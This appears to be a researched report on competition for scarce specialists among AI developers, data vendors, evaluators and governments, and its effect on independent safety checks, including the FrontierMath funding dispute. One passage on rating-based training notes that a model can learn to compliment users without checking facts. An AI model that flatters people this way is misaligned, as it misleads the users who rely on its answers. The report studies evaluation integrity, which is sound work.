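# Competition for Scarce Experts Among AI Developers, Evaluators and Governments

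## The buyers of expert time and the meaning of an independent check

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, depend on scarce specialists such as virologists, mathematicians, security researchers and scientists who study how to test AI. The organisations that check whether those models are safe depend on the same people. A specialist who joins a developer's staff, takes its money or signs its contracts may lose the standing to check that developer later. Competition for specialists therefore partly determines whether anyone outside a developer can reliably verify its safety claims.

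Policymakers increasingly want outsiders to check AI systems. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (CalMatters, 2026) describes the AI evaluators they are turning to as "a new class of professionals" and notes that these evaluators audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff a demanding audit regime. "The AI universe is a very small one," said Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills.

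Four kinds of buyer want these experts' time. Developers hire specialists to write training examples, grade a model's answers and decide which requests it should refuse. They also hire red-teamers, who look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it behave harmfully.

Much of that work reaches developers through data vendors, firms that recruit specialists and sell their output as training or test data. One vendor, Mercor, seeks doctoral-level biologists, including virologists, in its *Biology Expert (PhD)* listing. They would write prompts, grade answers for accuracy and handling of sensitive content, and sort conversations under set guidelines. No experience with AI is required. For its *Biology Research Expert (PhD)* role, Mercor wants researchers to show how experts reason through biological data, so that an unnamed "top AI lab" can use the record. Mercor also keeps a list of biologists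 that stays open even when no project is running, because new projects start at short notice.

Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, need specialists to build tests, run them and explain the results to ministers and agencies. Governments also need biologists for ordinary policy work and do not always keep them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing three former officials, reported that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

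Independent evaluators work outside the developer to test models or review safety claims. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. SecureBio, a Boston nonprofit, measures what models can do in biology. Auditors are also in this group, but they have the narrower task of checking whether a developer complies with a law, a standard or its own written promises. Evaluators and auditors both need people who can judge whether evidence supports a claim, which is a different job from producing the evidence.

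These buyers overlap more than the list suggests. METR receives money from the UK institute and has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI for the European Union. In Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Ben Mueller of SecureBio, writing with the outgoing head of SecureBio's AI group, says that all the frontier labs and all major government AI agencies work with that group. A government and a developer may therefore think they have two separate opinions on a model's biology skills when both came from the same team.

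### One virologist, four offers

Ruth Keller is a hypothetical virologist with a doctorate, eight years of laboratory experience and a university post that allows some outside work. She receives four offers in one month.

A developer offers her a full-time job with shares, in which she would red-team unreleased models and help decide what they should refuse. A data vendor offers part-time contract work on terms like Mercor's, writing prompts and grading answers for a client it does not name. A government institute offers a two-year post designing biology tests, which would bar her from outside paid work for AI companies. An independent evaluator offers piecework, writing hard questions about practical laboratory problems and reviewing other people's. It also says it may later want her as the biology expert on an audit of the developer that offered her the job.

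The evaluator's terms are based on a real invitation from SecureBio, which asked specialists for questions that a web search, or even a serious literature review by a biologist from another field, would not easily answer. SecureBio paid per question, let contributors stay anonymous and told them not to draft with AI tools. It promised to use the questions only for testing and to keep the underlying data away from developers.

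A fifth buyer would turn Keller away. Mercor's *Biology PhD (Virus Trial)*, a study with an AI lab, required participants to have five years of laboratory work and no significant virology experience. Half would use an AI assistant and the other half standard research tools. The design looks like an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people who lack the relevant skill, so Keller's knowledge would distort the results.

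On the terms above, her choices combine like this:

| Pair of offers | Can she take both? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor and evaluator | Usually | Neither contract is exclusive, and she never sells the same material twice |
| Institute and evaluator | Sometimes | The institute's limits on outside work |
| Vendor and institute | No | The ban on paid work for AI companies, if it covers their suppliers |
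| Developer and vendor | Very unlikely | The developer expects her full time, and the vendor may supply its rivals |
| Developer and institute | No | She would be testing her own employer |
| Developer and evaluator | No, for that developer's models | She would have a salary and shares riding on the result |

Vendor work and evaluator work are the easiest pair to combine on paper, but what Keller writes for one can compromise the other. Suppose she knows an unpublished trick for rescuing a failing cell culture. If she turns it into a test question for the evaluator and then into a training example for the vendor, a model trained on her example will pass her question, and the pass will show very little about its general skill in virology. SecureBio forbids firms to train on its tests and keeps a private reserve of tasks that it shares with nobody, but neither precaution helps much if the author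 of a question sells its contents elsewhere.

The order in which Keller accepts the offers also matters. If she writes questions this year and joins the developer next year, her questions remain valid, although she now knows part of a private test. If she joins the developer first, the evaluator has to decide how long she must wait, and what she must do with her shares, before she can help check the developer. Her position is also awkward if she is writing questions while the developer's job offer is unanswered. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the evaluators' own standard misses this last case.

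### Three conditions of an independent check

People often use "independent" to mean three things at once. A check on a developer's claim deserves to be called independent when the checker is competent to judge the claim, has access to the evidence that would show whether it is true, and is free from reward or punishment by the developer for the answer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats independence, expertise and access as separate requirements. So does the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside assessors who work inside a developer. The letter calls for evaluators whom no developer owns or governs, who have "deep relevant technical expertise", and who get as much access as highly privileged employees.

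Any two of the conditions can hold without the third. A developer's own safety staff have competence and access, but they work for the party whose claim is in question. A university virologist who tests the public version of a chatbot has competence and freedom, but cannot see how the model behaves with its safeguards off. An accountant with full access and no ties might see everything relevant and still miss the problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, made a similar point in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

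Developers do not always want all three. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, lists three uses for outside assessments: confirming claims, adding methodological independence and supplementing expertise. An assessor can supplement a developer's expertise without being independent of the developer. If Keller is paid to red-team a model for a week because the developer has no virologist, she may find real faults, but it would be a mistake to cite her work as an independent check.

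Independence from developers is also a matter of degree. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access from developers. SecureBio asks firms to cover the cost of some assessments, discloses this, and never lets payment depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum supported the development of SecureBio's best-known virology test. Even the most independent evaluators available still need something from the companies they evaluate, though this doesn't show that either group biases its findings.

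When experts are scarce, it is hard to meet all of these conditions at once. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 120 people could competently judge whether a model's safeguards against the misuse of virology work. If a third of them have no tie to the developer, 40 remain. If the developer would grant access to a quarter of those, 10 remain, and some of them will be busy. With 12,000 competent people, the same fractions would leave 1,000, and no condition would have to be relaxed.

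The real fractions are probably worse than independent draws would suggest, since people often learn how frontier models work while employed by the developers. Brundage and colleagues observe that many frontier AI experts hold shares in frontier companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. They propose accepting a small, controlled loss of independence. Lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company under audit, everyone else on the team would disclose theirs, and recent employees could serve as subcontractors with a narrow technical task.

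A checker can also give up some competence for a time by training academics who have many of the technical skills but have never audited anyone. Or it can give up access and test what is available to the public, as most outside assessments now do, according to the same paper. A fourth option is to check less, and the French government's AI evaluation institute has published advice on this. In the UK AI Security Institute's summary of that advice, evaluators short of time, computing power, access and expertise should first work out which results would bear on a decision.

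More access can reduce evaluators' freedom. Chiodo worries about evaluators who get a badge and a desk and go to Friday drinks with the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

The shortage of experts is not the only obstacle, since a developer can refuse access no matter how many qualified people are available. But scarcity weakens the case for requiring developers to grant access. Brundage and colleagues warn that a law demanding more audits than qualified people can perform encourages corner-cutting.

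### Subject specialists and evaluation scientists

"AI expert" can mean two kinds of people. A subject specialist like Keller knows whether an answer about virus isolation is right, whether a student would know it, and whether it could help someone cause harm. An evaluation scientist knows how AI tests fail, but may know no virology.

Much of the advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, concerns the many ways a test can fail. The tester's prompts may not bring out an ability the model has; bringing it out is called elicitation. The test may lack construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is meant to measure. It may be saturated, with the best models all scoring too high for it to separate them. It may also be contaminated,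 because the model saw the questions, or others in the same format, during training. The guide leaves out assessments that need domain expertise to judge professional-level work, and treats them as a separate kind of evaluation.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer document, shows the difference between the two skills. For the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions virology experts wrote and reviewed, it uses only the 107 questions that need no images and leaves out the other 172. Keller could confirm every answer to those 107, but judging whether a score on them predicts a score on all 279 takes skill in measurement. The report warns against assuming that it does.

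On the other test, which covers human pathogens, a score of 31% beats the median expert. But each expert answered a selection of questions tailored to their own field, so their scores are not directly comparable with that of a model that takes the full test. A biologist could easily miss this problem, which an evaluation scientist should ask about first.

Subject specialists also need this sort of supervision because their confidence can be misplaced. Donoughe, a biologist who ran SecureBio's AI group until 2026, writes that when studied carefully, scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and how much they agree on supposedly uncontroversial points. An answer key written by one confident expert is therefore a weak basis for grading.

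The two pools seem to differ a lot in size. SecureBio accepted question-writers with one year of graduate-level laboratory research. A great many people meet that requirement, though far fewer know the rarest techniques. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, lists 25 technical staff apart from its leadership. Some people do move between the pools, such as Jasper Götting, who trained as a bench virologist and now runs SecureBio's AI group. But he had worked on AI evaluation for two years before he took charge, and someone writing questions on a part-time contract learns little of what he learned.

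The balance between the pools may also shift. Donoughe points out that once models outperform the best scientists, those scientists can no longer supply the correct answers. He proposes tasks that experts cannot do but can verify, such as predicting the outcome of a new experiment. Keller would still have a role, though a smaller one than writing the answer key, and whoever designs the test would matter more.

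Subject experts and evaluation scientists therefore face different pressures. Data vendors recruit mainly subject experts, so exclusive contracts for expert networks and datasets should affect that group most. Better pay at developers mostly draws away evaluation scientists, who do similar full-time work at developers and evaluators, whereas a biologist who writes questions at weekends can work for a developer without leaving another employer. New audit laws raise demand for evaluation scientists first, and for biologists mainly as subcontractors. A developer's power to choose its testers or redact their reports affects evaluator organisations, and therefore the scientists who work for them.

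Nondisclosure agreements, which are contracts that forbid someone to reveal specified information, can silence people in both pools. People in both pools can also have conflicts of interest, though in different forms. An evaluation scientist's conflict is likely to come from an old job or shares, which a register can record. Keller's might come from three months of grading for a vendor that never told her who the client was, in which case she could not fully declare it even if she wanted to.

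## How developers and data vendors recruit specialists

Only the data vendor deals with the developer, so it can keep the developer's name from Keller. Developers spend a great deal of money through vendors. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that developers would spend over $10 billion on training data in 2025. About five companies accounted for most of that spending.

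Developers often keep their own pools of people who label and grade data. In *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, White, whose company supplies participants for research and AI training, tells Asplund that developers still buy from outside, sometimes for a second opinion and sometimes to reach people their own pools lack. They also spread their orders over several vendors, so a specialist who signs up with two vendors may work for two rival developers, or for the same developer through both.

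### One order, from specification to payment

Suppose a developer finds that its model gives poor advice about failing cell cultures. It asks a vendor for 500 laboratory problems, each with a grading guide, and specifies the writers' qualifications. At this point the developer's data team and the vendor's account staff know who the client is. Sometimes the vendor recruits through a second vendor. In early 2024 Scale AI, which was supplying developers with coding data, asked Mercor to find it 1,200 software engineers, according to The Verge. This put two companies between the engineers and the developers.

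The vendor then looks for authors. Handshake AI has an advantage because its parent company runs a job site with 20 million students and graduates. Its chief executive, Garrett Lord, says rivals spend thousands on recruiters who spam physicists on TikTok. Keller would see a listing that describes the field and the credentials but may not name the client.

Software does much of the vetting. Mercor began by using language models to read CVs and conduct interviews, and Labelbox, a smaller vendor, has an AI interviewer named Zara. A specialist can pass one of these interviews without knowing who the client is.

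Keller would sign her contract with the vendor, which would also set any confidentiality terms. At Surge AI, she might not even see the vendor's name. Surge takes contracts from developers but pays its workers through a subsidiary, Data Annotation Tech, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B revenue* (2025). She might still guess the developer from the model's writing style.

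Keller then writes a problem and a grading guide, or rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and avoid. In an invented example, she describes a culture in which the cells keep dying although the liquid around them looks clear. Her guide gives five points for suggesting a test for mycoplasma, a bacterium that is easy to miss under an ordinary microscope, three for starting again from an older frozen stock, and two for keeping the sick culture away from the others. It takes off four for adding antibiotics, so an answer that recommends both the test and the antibiotics scores one out of ten. During training, the model attempts the problem many times, a grader scores each attempt against the guide, and the training procedure makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely.

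People who have done this work told The Verge that refining a single guide can easily take ten hours or more. People in the industry say developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of guides for one training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 guides would take a million hours, or about 500 people working full time for a year.

Quality control comes next. A second specialist might attempt Keller's problem without seeing her guide, and software might flag guides that contradict each other. Neither check requires the client's name. Vendors compete on this step. Edwin Chen founded Surge after receiving badly labelled data from vendors in his jobs at Google, Twitter and Facebook, and Handshake bought Cleanlab, a data-quality firm, in January 2026, according to Augment's *Handshake*.

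The developer may receive Keller's guides without learning that she wrote them, and she knows little about the developer. White, the Prolific executive, told Asplund that vendors which manage the whole workforce for a client often operate as a "black box", though White has an interest in saying this because she sells a more transparent alternative. If White's description fits Keller's vendor and Keller later joins an audit of the developer, only the vendor could say whether she had worked for that developer.

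Finally, the vendor pays the specialist out of what the developer pays it. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting on the company's finances. At that rate, contractors receive about $100 of every $150 a developer spends.

### The main vendors

The five most important vendors are Mercor, Handshake, Surge, Scale and Turing. Mercor and Handshake have grown fastest. Surge overtook Scale in 2024 without outside investors. Scale lost customers in 2025 after Meta bought 49% of it, and has since put more of its money into software for businesses and governments. Turing, a former staffing agency, moved into training data after OpenAI approached it in 2022, and gained work when customers left Scale.

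The Information reported Handshake's revenue, and also Mercor's, which it saw in financial documents. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), gives its headcount in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Nguyen (2025) relays both of Surge's figures in *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire*. Scale gave its revenue to Forbes for *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

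| Vendor | Revenue | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million gross in the first half of 2026 | More than 5 million in its network |
| Handshake AI | Nearly $1 billion gross, annualised, in April 2026 | Recruits from a job site with 20 million users |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion in 2024 | More than 1 million contractors, by its founder's count |
| Scale AI | Just under $1 billion in 2025, including its software business | Hundreds of thousands of contributors |

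These revenue figures are not a reliable way to rank the vendors, because they cover different periods and gross revenue includes money the vendor passes on to contractors. According to Augment, Handshake keeps about $300 million of its nearly $1 billion in gross revenue after paying contractors.

The headcounts are even less precise. Foody describes more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Yet two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, or roughly $80 per person for six months. Assuming, for easy arithmetic, that contractors earned an average of $100 an hour, that sum would pay for about 3,900 people working full time. At $50 an hour, it would pay for 7,900. Many more will have worked part time, but most of the five million must have done little or no work in that half-year. Not everyone in a vendor's network should therefore be counted as having a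 tie to a developer.

Even so, vendors reach far more specialists than evaluators do. In 2025, Scale's then chief executive said that about 15% of its contributors had doctorates, according to TBPN Digest's *Scale AI interim CEO Jason Droege* (2025). If Scale had only 200,000 contributors, about 30,000 would have doctorates, compared with METR's total technical staff of 25.

### What the work offers, and what goes wrong

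The main attraction for someone in Keller's position is that she can keep her laboratory, her students and her pension, work from home in the evenings, and stop when a grant deadline comes. A staff post at an evaluator or a government institute would probably mean leaving the university, perhaps moving to another city, and risking several years on a young field. The vendor also pays by the hour. Evaluators can match this flexibility when they buy questions one at a time, as SecureBio did, but not when they need someone to run a whole assessment.

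Pay varies with the field. The Verge reported in 2025 that Surge paid around $30 an hour, more than Scale, and that vendors were offering higher and higher rates for more distinguished experts. Surge's rate is unlikely to attract a senior virologist, but it might attract doctoral students, who can also write good test questions. At the top of the market, Surge advertises winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court.

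Contractors complain first about pay and, more recently, about surveillance. Engineers whom Mercor found for Scale in 2024 said they had missed pay, and workers in California have sued both Scale and Surge over wages. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in the European Union against Outlier, Scale's platform for freelancers. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the complaints allege third-party tracking, repeated identity checks and unanswered requests for personal data. Scale says it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them.

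Contractors can also lose work through no fault of their own. Meta suspended its projects with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed them by late July, according to 茄子. Vendors can't protect contractors much from this because they depend on so few customers. The Information found that makers of AI models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Appen, an older vendor, once earned 80% of its revenue from five clients and has lost 97% of its peak market value.

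These drawbacks probably matter less to Keller than to someone who depends on the work for income, because she still has her university salary when a project is cancelled. Vendor work is therefore most attractive to people who already have secure jobs in their field, and evaluators looking for part-time reviewers want the same people.

### From ranking answers to building workplaces

In early 2025, the experts Mercor supplied often rated a model's answers or taught it a better approach, according to Palazzolo in *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*. Ratings are used in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score a chatbot's responses, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that the second model rates highly. A rating carries little information about why an answer was good, so a model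 can learn to compliment the user, because people like that, without learning to check its facts.

Grading guides list the criteria for judging a model's answer. The Verge gives an example from a medical test that OpenAI published, in which someone asks about an unresponsive neighbour. The model earns credit for advising the person to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and start CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The whole test has nearly 50,000 criteria.

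Developers also buy simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practises a job by clicking through imitation software, such as a copy of a food-delivery site or a company's sales database. Surge's CoreCraft simulates a customer-support organisation, and training in it improved a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks and outside tests, according to AI Engineer. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, Foody writes. Specialists still have to decide what counts as doing the job well, but programmers do more of the work of building the environments.

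Chen told The Verge that developers still buy the earlier kinds of data as well as the new ones. Vendors said demand was highest in fields where a grader can verify the answer and the work is worth a lot of money. Software engineering came first, followed by finance and consulting. Mathematics, physics and chemistry were also in demand, and Snorkel AI, another vendor, had a request for woodworking. Going by that list, vendors compete harder for the programmers whom security evaluators need than for virologists.

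The shift from rating answers to writing grading guides matters for independent evaluation because evaluators need similar guides. Rating two answers takes subject knowledge and a few minutes, while writing a guide also requires deciding in advance what a correct answer must contain, which mistakes are serious, and whether two graders would agree. Vendors are in effect teaching thousands of specialists part of an evaluation scientist's job, at the developers' expense. If those specialists later work for evaluators, more people will be competent to do independent checks. Whether they can make that move will depend on their contracts and on whether anyone can establish whom they worked for.

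Vendors have also begun to sell evaluations. Scale's head of research told The Verge that the company hopes customers will use its tests to find gaps in their models and then buy the missing data from Scale. This gives Scale a financial interest in finding gaps, though its tests may still be good.

### Stronger models and the demand for specialists in 2026

Better models could plausibly need fewer human teachers. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told The Verge that if developers are right about where AI is heading, the need for human data will fall as performance rises. White told Asplund that demand for academic specialists would not last forever, since models were already starting to know more than the experts who trained them.

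Mercor's spending on human work roughly tripled on an annual basis between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Its gross revenue in those six months was 70% higher than in the whole of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. A vendor can increase revenue by selling software while paying fewer people, but Mercor's payments to contractors also rose. Given the profit margin that 茄子 reports, contractors received at most 73% of Mercor's 2025 revenue, or no more than $265 million. They received about two-thirds of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $410 million.

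Some of Mercor's growth may have come at Scale's expense, so it can't be taken as the growth of the whole market. But Handshake was growing even faster, from $550 million a year in January to nearly $1 billion in April. Buyers are also spreading geographically. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

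In December 2026, Scale laid off dozens of employees from the team that serves AI developers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it is still investing in that business. The layoffs are the clearest sign that developers want fewer specialists, but they are weak evidence because they affected staff rather than contractors and Scale had troubles of its own.

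Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He is selling that knowledge, but the mechanism is plausible. Almost any biology graduate could correct an early chatbot, but few people can spot the mistakes of a model that has learned the textbooks, and developers have to find those people. Much work also remains untested. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts only 208 of 923 American occupations with meaningful coverage in its index of AI tests, and only 15 of 60 in science. If Foody is right, developers will increasingly need the same rare experts whom evaluators need most, even if the total number of contractors eventually falls.

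Mercor has told investors that AI developers' share of its revenue will fall below a third by 2030, as start-ups and large companies buy more, according to 茄子. The forecast comes from a company raising money. If it came true, specialists would have fewer ties to the developers they might one day check, but banks and software companies would compete for their spare time instead.

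## Exclusive contracts for datasets and expert networks

A vendor of laboratory problems can sell the same set to many developers, or sell it to one and promise not to sell it to anyone else. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build simulated workplaces for training. Two founders independently told them that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

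Those prices are for finished tasks and environments, not for the people who write them. A developer can own every problem Keller has written and have no claim on her next one. Other contracts reach further. People loosely call at least five arrangements exclusive, and each would affect her differently:

| Arrangement | What the buyer gets | What Keller can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of a commissioned dataset | The problems and answers, permanently | Write new problems for anyone, but not resell the old ones |
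| A period of sole access | A head start on rivals | Write new problems for anyone, while the vendor waits to resell the old ones |
| Reserved vendor capacity | First call on the vendor's specialists | Work for anyone in the hours she has not promised to the vendor |
| A ban on working for rivals | Her absence from other buyers' projects | Only work that the ban does not cover |
| An ownership stake in the vendor | A share of the profits, and perhaps influence or information | Whatever her own contract allows |

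Only the ban can directly stop Keller from working for an independent evaluator, and its effect depends on the wording. If her contract forbids work for "competing AI developers", she can still write questions for SecureBio, which is not a developer. If it forbids work for "any organisation that trains or tests AI models", she can't, even if the vendor never had evaluators in mind. A court might refuse to enforce either version, depending on where she works and whether the law there treats a freelancer like an employee. But people without lawyers often obey clauses that no court would enforce. If the vendor guarantees her no hours, she has good reason to refuse the ban or charge for it.

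Reserved capacity matters mostly in small fields. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main thing the big vendors add is that "they have the guys", so they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire. Contracts for environments often cost six or seven figures a quarter. Suppose a developer spends $1 million in a quarter, two-thirds of it goes to specialists, as at Mercor, and they earn $100 an hour. That pays for about 13 people working full time. This is a tiny share of all programmers, but it might be most of the virologists an evaluator could call who can grow a particular difficult virus.

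Owning a dataset can also deprive others of scarce material. A mathematician may have only a handful of unpublished problems hard enough to test a leading model, and once a developer owns them, nobody else can use them as a private test.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced a test called FrontierMath. More than 60 mathematicians had written original problems for it and signed agreements to keep them confidential. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days.

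On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. That day Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch had agreed not to reveal the funding until then.

Epoch set out the terms the following month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them permanently. It could read all the problems and solutions, but Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50 it was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and answers to anyone else, so OpenAI was the only developer with access to them.

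Many of the mathematicians knew none of this. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Epoch had not told them even when o3 came out, and that most people believed only Epoch would ever run the test. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments and wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying and what OpenAI could see. Epoch later said the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. These accounts can both be true if Epoch was allowed to mention the sponsor but not name it. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that a lab was paying. If it had told all of them, they could at least have asked who would see their work before they handed it over.

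Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters wanted the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

Other commenters thought the promise did not address the main advantage of having the test. A developer that holds a test can run it on dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever training method scores best, so the test guides its research even if it never trains on the problems. A developer without a copy gets a score for a finished model, which is much less useful for deciding what to try next. Some mathematicians may have contributed in order to warn the public about dangerous progress, and these commenters saw OpenAI's access as a betrayal of them. One commenter disagreed and thought the benefit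 of informing the public probably outweighed any help to OpenAI.

The withheld solutions were meant to show whether OpenAI's access had inflated its scores, but they could not yet do so when OpenAI announced the o3 result. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in January 2025 that he believed the score was legitimate but that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on a set it was still developing.

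The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that the plan would not work. OpenAI would have the text of the 50 problems, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them, perhaps the ones who wrote them. He compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who sees every possible exam question in advance and hires help with the answers. Other developers could not do the same because they had no right to see the problems.

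Later results partly test these worries. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scores separately for the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and for the rest. Tier 4 is a set of especially hard problems that Epoch added to FrontierMath later.

| Part of the test | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
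| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

If the solutions had leaked into training, the model should have done better in the first column. It did better there on Tiers 1–3 but much worse on Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because the withheld sets are small. The 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the data are consistent with both no advantage and an advantage of about 25 points.

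Romer's objection also still applies to Tiers 1–3. OpenAI has the text of all 290 problems in those tiers, so the comparison can show whether having the solutions helped, but not whether having the questions did. For 20 Tier 4 problems, Epoch withholds the questions as well as the solutions, and the model solved 11 of them. Romer had bet that Epoch would never get to assess o3 objectively, but Epoch has at least published withheld-set results for a later OpenAI model.

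In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of the test that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Sole access also meant that OpenAI's rivals could check only a dozen public problems for such errors, and could not tell whether their models had lost points on the rest because of a faulty answer key.

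Epoch has since changed its rules. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged that giving access only to OpenAI had "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models. He committed Epoch to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing them or by letting any company pay to use them. Epoch would also tell all contributors who was funding a benchmark and name the funders when it released the benchmark.

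These changes did not undo the old contract, and OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the June 2026 version of FrontierMath. But the next test in the series, Open Problems, belongs to Epoch AI alone and has support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It consists of unsolved problems, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. Anyone may buy these programs, though Epoch's *FrontierMath* page lists OpenAI as the only buyer so far.

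### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025, and Scale said it would remain independent, Fortune (2025) reported. The deal did not include an exclusive supply of data. The stake carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). But Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to Meta to work on "superintelligence", took a small group of colleagues with him, and kept his seat on Scale's board.

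Several of Meta's direct rivals were also Scale customers, and they reacted within days. Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to leave and had already talked to Scale's competitors about taking over much of the work. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were reportedly looking to pull back too. OpenAI's finance chief first said the company would keep working with Scale, but by June 19 Fortune reported that OpenAI was phasing out the work. According to Verdict, OpenAI had already reduced its reliance on Scale months earlier, so the deal was not the only reason.

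These customers feared that Meta would learn what they were working on from their orders for training data. A developer that asks for 500 problems about failing cell cultures shows its vendor where its model is weak, and the grading guides show what it considers a good answer. Scale's former chief executive now worked for Meta and still sat on Scale's board, which was enough to make rivals nervous even without Meta having a vote at Scale.

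About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14% of its workforce, according to Faisal. Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that by July 2026 Scale's software applications business was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. The break with rivals may not have been complete, since in December 2026 Faisal still named OpenAI and Google among the labs whose models Scale's data team helps to improve.

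The deal divided Scale's customers more than it restricted specialists. A biologist on Scale's platform could still sign up with Mercor, and may have had to if her projects disappeared. If Meta hoped to deprive its rivals of experts, buying a stake in one vendor was a poor way to do it, because the rivals could move their orders to other vendors and the experts could follow.

The deal complicated specialists' financial ties to AI developers. Someone who had worked only on Google's projects through Scale was now paid by a company that Meta half owned. If an evaluator later asked whether Meta had ever paid her, she could truthfully say no. To find the connection, the evaluator would have to ask which vendors she had worked through, then find out who owned them at the time.

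Developers can also avoid leaks through vendors by doing more of the work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. This saves developers the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. But a specialist hired directly by a developer has a much closer tie to it than one who works through a vendor, so evaluators may lose more experts because developers fear leaks than because of exclusive contracts.

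### Lawsuits over trade secrets

A company that can't stop employees from leaving can still sue over what they take. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor in federal court in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025), Scale alleges that Eugene Ling, its former head of engagement management, downloaded more than 100 customer strategy documents and other proprietary files to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. Scale also alleges that he met Foody, Mercor's chief executive, before leaving Scale.

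Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha said the company had hired many people from Scale but had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. According to his account in Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Ling had told Mercor about some old documents, which Mercor had never opened, and Mercor had offered to have him destroy them. Scale's spokesperson replied that this would destroy key evidence.

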